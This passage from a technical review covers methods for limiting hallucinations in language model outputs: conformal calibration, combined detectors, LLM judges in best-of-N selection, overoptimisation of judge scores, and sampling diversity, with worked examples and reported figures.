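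To calibrate τ, they draw 20 responses for each labelled prompt and calculate the probability of returning one with a false claim:

risk(τ) = (1 − β) × share that pass and are wrong / (β + (1 − β) × share that pass)

If 10 of 20 pass and two of those are wrong, the risk is 0.09 / 0.55, or 16%. A higher threshold can make this worse. If it removes five of the correct responses and neither of the wrong ones, the risk rises to 0.09 / 0.325, or 28%. The calibration therefore replaces the risk at each threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. It then chooses the lowest τ for which

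(sum of these risks over n prompts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new prompt. With 632 calibration prompts and α = 10%, it lowers the permitted average risk only slightly, from 10% to 9.86%.

This guarantees that a new response contains a false claim with probability at most α, however bad the scores are. The probability is averaged over possible calibration sets, so unlike Quach and colleagues' guarantee, this one has no δ to limit how often an unlucky set leads to a higher error rate. The guarantee is exact if the system draws 20 responses for the new prompt and picks from them in the same way. If the system instead keeps sampling until a response passes, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration samples per prompt.

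In their experiments, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote biographies of 682 people and other subjects, and solutions to 500 maths problems. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims, using Wikipedia for the biographies and reference solutions for the maths. Both this method and their version of Mohri and Hashimoto's met their error limits. They differed in how useful the outputs were:

- On the maths problems, deleting claims left very many solutions incomplete once the target was 60% error-free or higher. With posterior sampling, the solutions that the system did give became more often complete as the target rose.
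- On the biographies, GPT-5.4 rated the responses from posterior sampling as more complete and helpful than the edited ones when the system answered. When refusals counted too, it preferred the edited biographies.

The second result depends on how much a reader values a partial answer over none. It also shows how refusals help meet the guarantee, since they count as outputs without errors. If a system declines half the time and 10% of its answers contain an error, only 5% of its outputs do. On the biographies, the answers from posterior sampling were slightly less likely to be entirely correct than the edited ones. Anyone using such a system should also ask for the error rate among actual answers.

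The value of β matters because a system can't sample forever. The chance that 50 draws include no refusal is 0.5% with β = 0.1 but 61% with β = 0.01. When Emmenegger and colleagues capped sampling at 50 attempts and counted every prompt without a result as an error, the limits still held for β of 0.1 and 0.2 but not for much smaller values at strict targets. Returning a refusal after the last attempt solved the problem.

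These experiments concern factuality, because the model wrote the biographies without a source. But the guarantee holds for any score, so a checker that compares claims with an article could replace GPT-4o's estimates. The evidence on usefulness is weaker than the evidence on error rates because it comes from the model that labelled the claims, not from human raters.

### Combining several detectors

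Setting a separate threshold for each of several imperfect scores, and rejecting any output that fails one, increases the rate of false alarms. Four independent checks that each raise a false alarm 10% of the time would together raise at least one 34% of the time. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine scores in a way that controls the overall false alarm rate.

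Their calibration set contains only prompts that the model answers reliably. For a new prompt, each score becomes a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

A high score means a likely hallucination. If 19 of 999 reliable prompts score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.02. The method sorts the p-values from K scores and flags the prompt if, for any position j, the j-th smallest is at most

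α / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × j / K

The full version also divides by a small safety factor. With four scores and α = 0.1, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.030, 0.034 and 0.200. The first two are above their limits, but the third is below 0.036, so the method flags the prompt. Three moderately suspicious scores are therefore enough to flag a prompt together, although a single score would have to be extreme to do so alone.

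All four scores in the experiments measure how much 20 sampled answers differ. The table shows the percentage of hallucination-prone prompts detected at a 10% false alarm rate, for four models on CoQA, a question-answering collection whose questions come with a passage, and TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions.

| Score | CoQA, average | CoQA, lowest | TriviaQA, average | TriviaQA, lowest |
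|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 61.8 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 29.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 53.3 | 50.5 | 81.0 | 75.9 |
| Semantic entropy, other clustering | 65.7 | 56.3 | 85.0 | 77.8 |
| Spectral score | 64.4 | 61.1 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| All four combined | 65.4 | 57.2 | 86.7 | 81.7 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings, and the spectral score roughly estimates the number of meanings. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli emphasise that the combination is reliable across models and collections. It avoids the collapse of word overlap on TriviaQA, but the spectral score alone had almost the same averages as the combination and a better worst case on both collections. The combination is mainly useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which score will work.

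The method can't detect mistakes that all the samples repeat unless one of its scores uses the source. The theoretical guarantee covers only false alarms, but readers are harmed by missed hallucinations, which calibrating on reliable prompts can't limit. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli reached the 10% false alarm rate in the table by adjusting the limits experimentally rather than by relying on the theory, and their usual 1,000 calibration prompts were too few for a strong theoretical guarantee.

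## Large language models as judges in best-of-N selection

Calibrating a conformal threshold requires labelled examples, which many developers don't have. A simpler approach is best-of-N selection with a second language model as the judge. Its success depends on whether the judge can tell apart several answers to the same request and whether the answers differ enough for the choice to matter.

### Good correlation, poor choices

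Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested judges on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses. Three came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a Llama model with 405 billion. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data, and calculated

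recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best response − quality of random choice)

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, which many developers would consider good enough, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its recovery was 21.0%.

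An invented example shows how the two correlations can differ. A judge scores three candidate summaries for each of three articles. Each cell gives a summary's true quality, followed by the judge's score in brackets.

| Article | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news item | 95 (88) | 90 (90) | 85 (92) | C |
| Long report | 75 (68) | 70 (70) | 65 (72) | C |
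| Court ruling | 55 (48) | 50 (50) | 45 (52) | C |

The correlation over all nine summaries is 0.94, but the judge picks the worst summary every time. Its scores track how hard each article is to summarise. That difficulty accounts for most of the variation but doesn't help in choosing between summaries of the same article. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's scores.

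The judge in the example would work much better as a filter with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 80, it would pass all three summaries of the news item and reject the other six, as the true scores would. A fixed threshold mostly separates good summaries of one article from bad summaries of another, which this judge does well.

Landesberg also compared five judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

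| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as a simple model predicts. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a response that the judge scores z standard deviations above the prompt's average has a true score that is, on average, r × z standard deviations above it, where r is the within-prompt correlation. Choosing by the judge's score therefore gains a fraction r of what a perfect judge would gain. A developer can estimate r from a few hundred labelled candidates before relying on a judge.

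Very bad candidates make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. It ordered a normal and an unhelpful response correctly 98.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for two normal ones (not counting ties). This gap is another reason to use a judge mainly to remove bad candidates.

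All these figures concern general response quality, but faithfulness judges can have the same problem. In the earlier test by Ri and colleagues, the judge with the highest overall correlation did little better than chance at choosing between two summaries. That judge was Mistral 7B, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

### Ties and direct comparisons

Part of the problem with GPT-5 as a judge was that it used only about 20 different scores. It gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, and for 99% of prompts the top response tied with at least one other, so the choice among the tied responses was random.

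One way to reduce ties is to score each response several times and average the results. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another way is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. This produces finer scores from a single call but requires token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT is the only leading family that still provides them across several releases. Claude never provided them, and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro.

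A third remedy is to ask the judge which of two responses is better instead of having it score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the pairs included 500 easy ones that raise both recovery figures. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time.

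The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four responses. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, and the comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens. For GPT-5, recovery was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. That second test covered only 40 prompts, but 79.8% is almost five standard errors above the 21.0% from the main test, so something besides chance must have differed. Until someone explains the gap, it is safest to test both methods on the task at hand. A judge can also see every candidate at once, as in Yuan and Zhang's study.

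### Why the winner is overrated

If a judge's score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error, the candidate with the highest score is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have a large positive error. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The judge overrates the winner more as N grows. If true quality and the judge's error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, the judge overrates the winner by an average of 7.3 points with four candidates, 12.5 with 16 and 16.6 with 64. In this example, the winner's true quality exceeds the average candidate's by the same amounts, so more candidates still help, although each new one adds less. The overrating matters mainly because it makes the winner's score a poor estimate of its quality. A threshold calibrated on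 single outputs will pass too many bad ones if a system applies it to best-of-N winners.

More candidates do harm when the very highest scores are misleading. Suppose a candidate's chance of being faithful equals its rank on the judge's scale, from 0 for the lowest scores to 1 for the highest, except in the top 5%. Those candidates are near-copies with one wrong detail, so only 20% of them are faithful. If r(u) is the chance of being faithful at rank u, then

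faithful share of winners = ∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

| Candidates | Winner comes from the misleading 5% | Winner is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 46% |
| 4 | 19% | 66% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% |
| 64 | 96% | 23% |

The best N here is five. Beyond that, each extra candidate is more likely to supply a convincing mistake than a better answer.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this pattern with the same formula. They prove that as N grows, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. The outcome depends on how true quality relates to the judge's score, especially at high scores.

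They tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with artificial scores that became misleading at the top. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a gentler selection rule achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N once N reached about 50. The gentler rule picks candidate i with probability

P(i) = e^(λ × sᵢ) / Σ e^(λ × sⱼ)

where s is the judge's score and λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. With λ = 10, a candidate that scores 0.9 beats one that scores 0.8 only 73% of the time. In a more realistic test with small trained judges, Khalaf and colleagues again found runs in which quality rose and then fell.

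This method also needs labels, because setting λ or N well requires some candidates whose true quality is known. Developers who have labels can try several values of N and choose the one where quality peaks. Combining the scores of several checkers should help too, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that groups of judges reduce the problem without eliminating it. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a variant of best-of-N that provably avoids the decline in quality when success means winning pairwise comparisons.

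This work also concerns general quality, but a faithfulness judge seems likely to have the same weakness, because checkers are known to overrate unfaithful text that copies most of its wording from the source. The N at which this starts to do harm has to be measured for each judge and generator.

### Scores for partly hallucinated text

Candidates for the same source often differ by a single sentence or detail, so a judge has to notice small amounts of invented content. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) measured how scores fall as that amount grows. They used customer service chats, reviews and property descriptions from Expedia, the travel company where they work.

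Jing and colleagues' data contained too few natural errors, so they had GPT-4o create some. For an intrinsic hallucination, it changed a fact, such as a booking price of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50. For an extrinsic one, it kept the fact and added an unsupported claim, such as that the price was roughly that of a new iPhone 14. They then took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced between zero and five sentences in each with altered versions. The table gives average scores, where 5 means entirely faithful. HHEM is an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters.

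| Scorer | No altered sentences | All sentences have a changed fact | All sentences have an unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| HHEM | 4.25 | 1.55 | 3.27 |
| HHEM, tuned on unsupported additions | 4.16 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

The strongest language models used nearly the whole scale. Claude 3 Haiku gave high scores to almost everything, and the small Llama model gave low scores even to faithful summaries, so the two would need very different thresholds.

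HHEM was especially poor at detecting additions. Summaries with an unsupported addition in every sentence scored 3.27 on average on the five-point scale. If Jing and colleagues converted HHEM's original 0-to-1 scores evenly to that scale, this corresponds to 0.57, which would pass the conventional threshold of 0.5. Tuning fixed this in the test, but GPT-4o wrote both the tuning and test examples, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of addition.

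The difference between no altered sentences and one matters most for selection. A single changed fact lowered GPT-4's average score from 4.90 to 3.23, but a single unsupported addition lowered it only to 4.13. A threshold of 4 would usually reject an output with one changed fact but often accept one with an unsupported addition. This is partly because the scoring instructions allowed a middle score for unsupported details that did not harm the reader.

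GPT-4 also wrongly gave the lowest score to 6.8% of faithful sentences, mostly because they left out information from the source, which is an omission and not a hallucination. It repeatedly passed a sentence in which an inserted "not" reversed the source's statement that a card charge still being processed would be dropped automatically.

Asking for an explanation along with the score made GPT-4 stricter. Summaries with an addition in every sentence scored 1.29 with an explanation and 2.16 without one. But explanations raised the time per summary from 1.5 to 6.8 seconds, compared with 0.007 seconds for HHEM. At the prices Jing and colleagues paid, judging 16 candidates with GPT-4 would have cost about 72 cents. Prices have since fallen, but the team's suggestion to screen with a fast model before using a stronger one still makes sense, provided the fast model's threshold is lenient enough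 to keep good rewrites.

### The accuracy of current faithfulness judges

The judges in that study are now old, and recent accuracy figures vary with the test. On LLM-AggreFact, described in the first section, the best systems had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% in November 2026. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a judge called FaithJudge, running on OpenAI's o3-mini-high, reached 84% on another collection of summaries. It tended to miss hallucinations, which is the more harmful error for a filter. Some of the apparent errors came from the human labels, since the annotators often disagreed on borderline cases.

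*Averaging Bias* (2026) compares judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 28.6%. These rates are not comparable with the balanced accuracies, because if 90% of sentences are faithful, a judge that labels every sentence faithful disagrees on only 10% but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

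Recent LLM judges can disagree widely about the same text. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each checked 1,000 summaries from BanSum, a Bengali collection. Sonnet found hallucinations in 25.5% of them, while GPT-5.2 found none and so would have removed nothing as a filter. A human check of 200 cases showed that GPT-5.2 was too generous, giving high scores despite small factual errors. This is surprising because GPT-5.2 was the best judge in Landesberg's comparison, and it suggests that a good judge of general quality is not necessarily a good judge of faithfulness. The language may also have affected the results. *Real-World Summarization* also found that judges consistently report too many or too few errors, depending on the model.

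### Why extra samples repeat

Best-of-N selection cannot improve the output when all N candidates are the same, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a prompt has 11 good answers, and a model gives one of them a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.01. Sixteen samples would contain about 2.5 different answers on average, compared with about 8.6 if all 11 were equally likely.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, study this problem in 14 language models. They define validity as the total probability a model gives to acceptable outputs, and diversity as

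diversity = e^H / number of valid outputs

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the valid outputs alone. For the model with 11 good answers, H is 0.56 and e^H is 1.74, so it behaves as if it had fewer than two answers. Its diversity is 0.16, while a model that used all 11 equally would score 1.

They identify two causes. First, the model's probabilities don't rank all the acceptable tokens above the unacceptable ones, so any method that keeps only the most probable tokens, such as nucleus sampling, must either lose good continuations or admit bad ones. Second, the model concentrates its probability on a few good tokens. Raising the temperature spreads the probability out, but much of it goes to the tens of thousands of bad tokens that the model ranks lowest.

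The task of naming a random US state isolates the second cause. The model ranked every valid token above every invalid one, so keeping exactly the right number of tokens gave perfect validity and diversity, but the usual sampling methods don't identify that number. GPT-5.5 has a similar problem when asked for a random city, repeatedly answering "Valparaíso, Chile".

The loss of diversity grows with the length of the text. Under simplified assumptions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if a model's output is almost always valid, temperature sampling limits its diversity to roughly 1/2^m, where m is the number of points at which the model has a real choice. With ten such points, the limit is about 0.1%.

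To estimate how much variety the standard methods miss, the researchers used a judge to find the acceptable tokens for the first two steps of an answer, sampled only from those tokens, and then generated the rest normally. They tuned the other methods to maximize diversity while keeping validity at 0.8 or higher. Self-BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 1 here.

| Method | Difference in meaning | Self-BLEU |
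|---|---|---|
| Tokens approved by a judge | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Fixed number of top tokens | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No restriction | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Intervening at just two tokens made the answers noticeably more diverse in meaning, although the results differed a lot between prompts. The same approach could work with a faithfulness checker, which would let a generator use unlikely but supported wording.

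The study's title is slightly broader than its main experiments, which vary the sampling settings but not the number of samples. The study also defines validity without reference to a source text. When a model is asked for a random state, every valid answer should be equally likely, but a summary should often concentrate on the main facts, so low diversity is less clearly a defect there.

Drawing separate samples may also be a poor way to get variety from some models. Gu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, asked models to write long lists of numbers in given proportions. In a task where no number should have appeared more than 20% of the time, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 typically put over 90% of the probability on a single number at each step. That number changed from step to step, so the complete lists came close to the requested proportions. A model like this might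 produce more varied summaries if asked for several in one response than if asked for one summary several times. That remains to be tested, and the models in the study are fairly old.

### Counting diversity only among acceptable outputs

Random strings of words are extremely diverse but useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count diversity only among outputs that meet a quality standard. In its simplest form, their measure is

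effective diversity = number of different valid meanings / number of samples

In the museum example at the start of this article, the source supports three of the six candidates, but all three have the same meaning, so the effective diversity is 1/6.

The experiments tested the idea on programming because a computer can check the results. Models wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and always produced an output, and two programs had the same meaning if they gave identical outputs on every test. For 100 creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged both quality and similarity.

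The main comparison was between models trained only on example answers and models also trained on preferences between answers. The table gives the difference in standard deviations. A positive number means the preference-trained models were more diverse.

| Measure | Programs | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Difference in meaning, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
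| Effective diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Difference in meaning, valid programs only | −1.31 | – |

The preference-trained models look less diverse in meaning across all outputs regardless of quality, but more diverse across only the acceptable ones, because they produce many more of them. The last row shows that their valid programs still duplicate each other more often.

Which result matters for a filter depends on how the system samples. If it draws a fixed number of outputs and keeps those that pass, a preference-trained model should yield a larger number of distinct outputs. If it keeps sampling until, say, five outputs pass, a model without preference training may give a more varied five but also produce more rejected samples.

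The statistical comparisons for programs used a pairwise version of the measure that, as printed, gives full credit to a pair with one valid and one invalid program, so a set can score as more diverse because some of its programs fail. The formula for creative writing avoids this by multiplying the difference between two texts by the quality of both. Replacing quality with a faithfulness score would give a useful measure for summaries, although faithfulness is harder to check reliably than whether a program runs. Shypula and colleagues have shown that the ranking changes only in tests on programs and stories.

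### Diversity without a trade-off

Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, makes samples more varied without changing the probabilities of any single sample. The method builds on arithmetic sampling, which places the possible next tokens around a circle, each with an arc as long as its probability. Ordinary sampling picks K independent points on the circle. Arithmetic sampling picks one random starting point p and spaces the rest evenly:

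pᵢ = (p + (i − 1)/K) mod 1

Each point on its own is still equally likely to fall anywhere, but the K points are less likely to fall on the same token. Sato's addition, DAST, rearranges the circle so that tokens with similar meanings are neighbours. In the usual order, "Christmas" and "christmas" are far apart, so two evenly spaced points can land on both and produce the same answer twice. Rearranging the vocabulary takes a few minutes per model, and sampling takes about two extra microseconds per token.

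Sato tested four small models on ProtoQA, a set of survey questions with several common answers. With three samples per question, both forms of arithmetic sampling covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the common answers than independent sampling did. DAST accounted for at most 0.33 points of that gain, so nearly all of it came from the older form of arithmetic sampling.

Sato also proves that any output with probability P is certain to appear if K is at least 1/P. This guarantee is useful for short answers. An answer with a probability of 1% must appear in 100 samples, while independent sampling would miss it 37% of the time. The guarantee has no practical value for a specific summary. The reference summary with a log loss of 121, in the section on Composition Sampling, would require more than 10⁵² samples.

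The experiments don't measure faithfulness, but the method's effect on it can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose an article states that a museum will reopen in June, and a model writes "June" with probability 0.60, "July" with 0.25 and "autumn" with 0.15. For three samples:

| | Independent | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that say June | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| None says June | 6.4% | 0% |
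| All three say June | 21.6% | 0% |
| At least one says July | 57.8% | 75% |

The title's claim holds in the sense that the average faithfulness of the candidates stays the same, but the effect on the selected answer depends on the judge. A perfect judge would return "June" every time instead of 93.6% of the time. A judge that always overrated the "July" sentence would return it 75% of the time instead of 57.8%, because a more varied set of candidates is more likely to contain that mistake.
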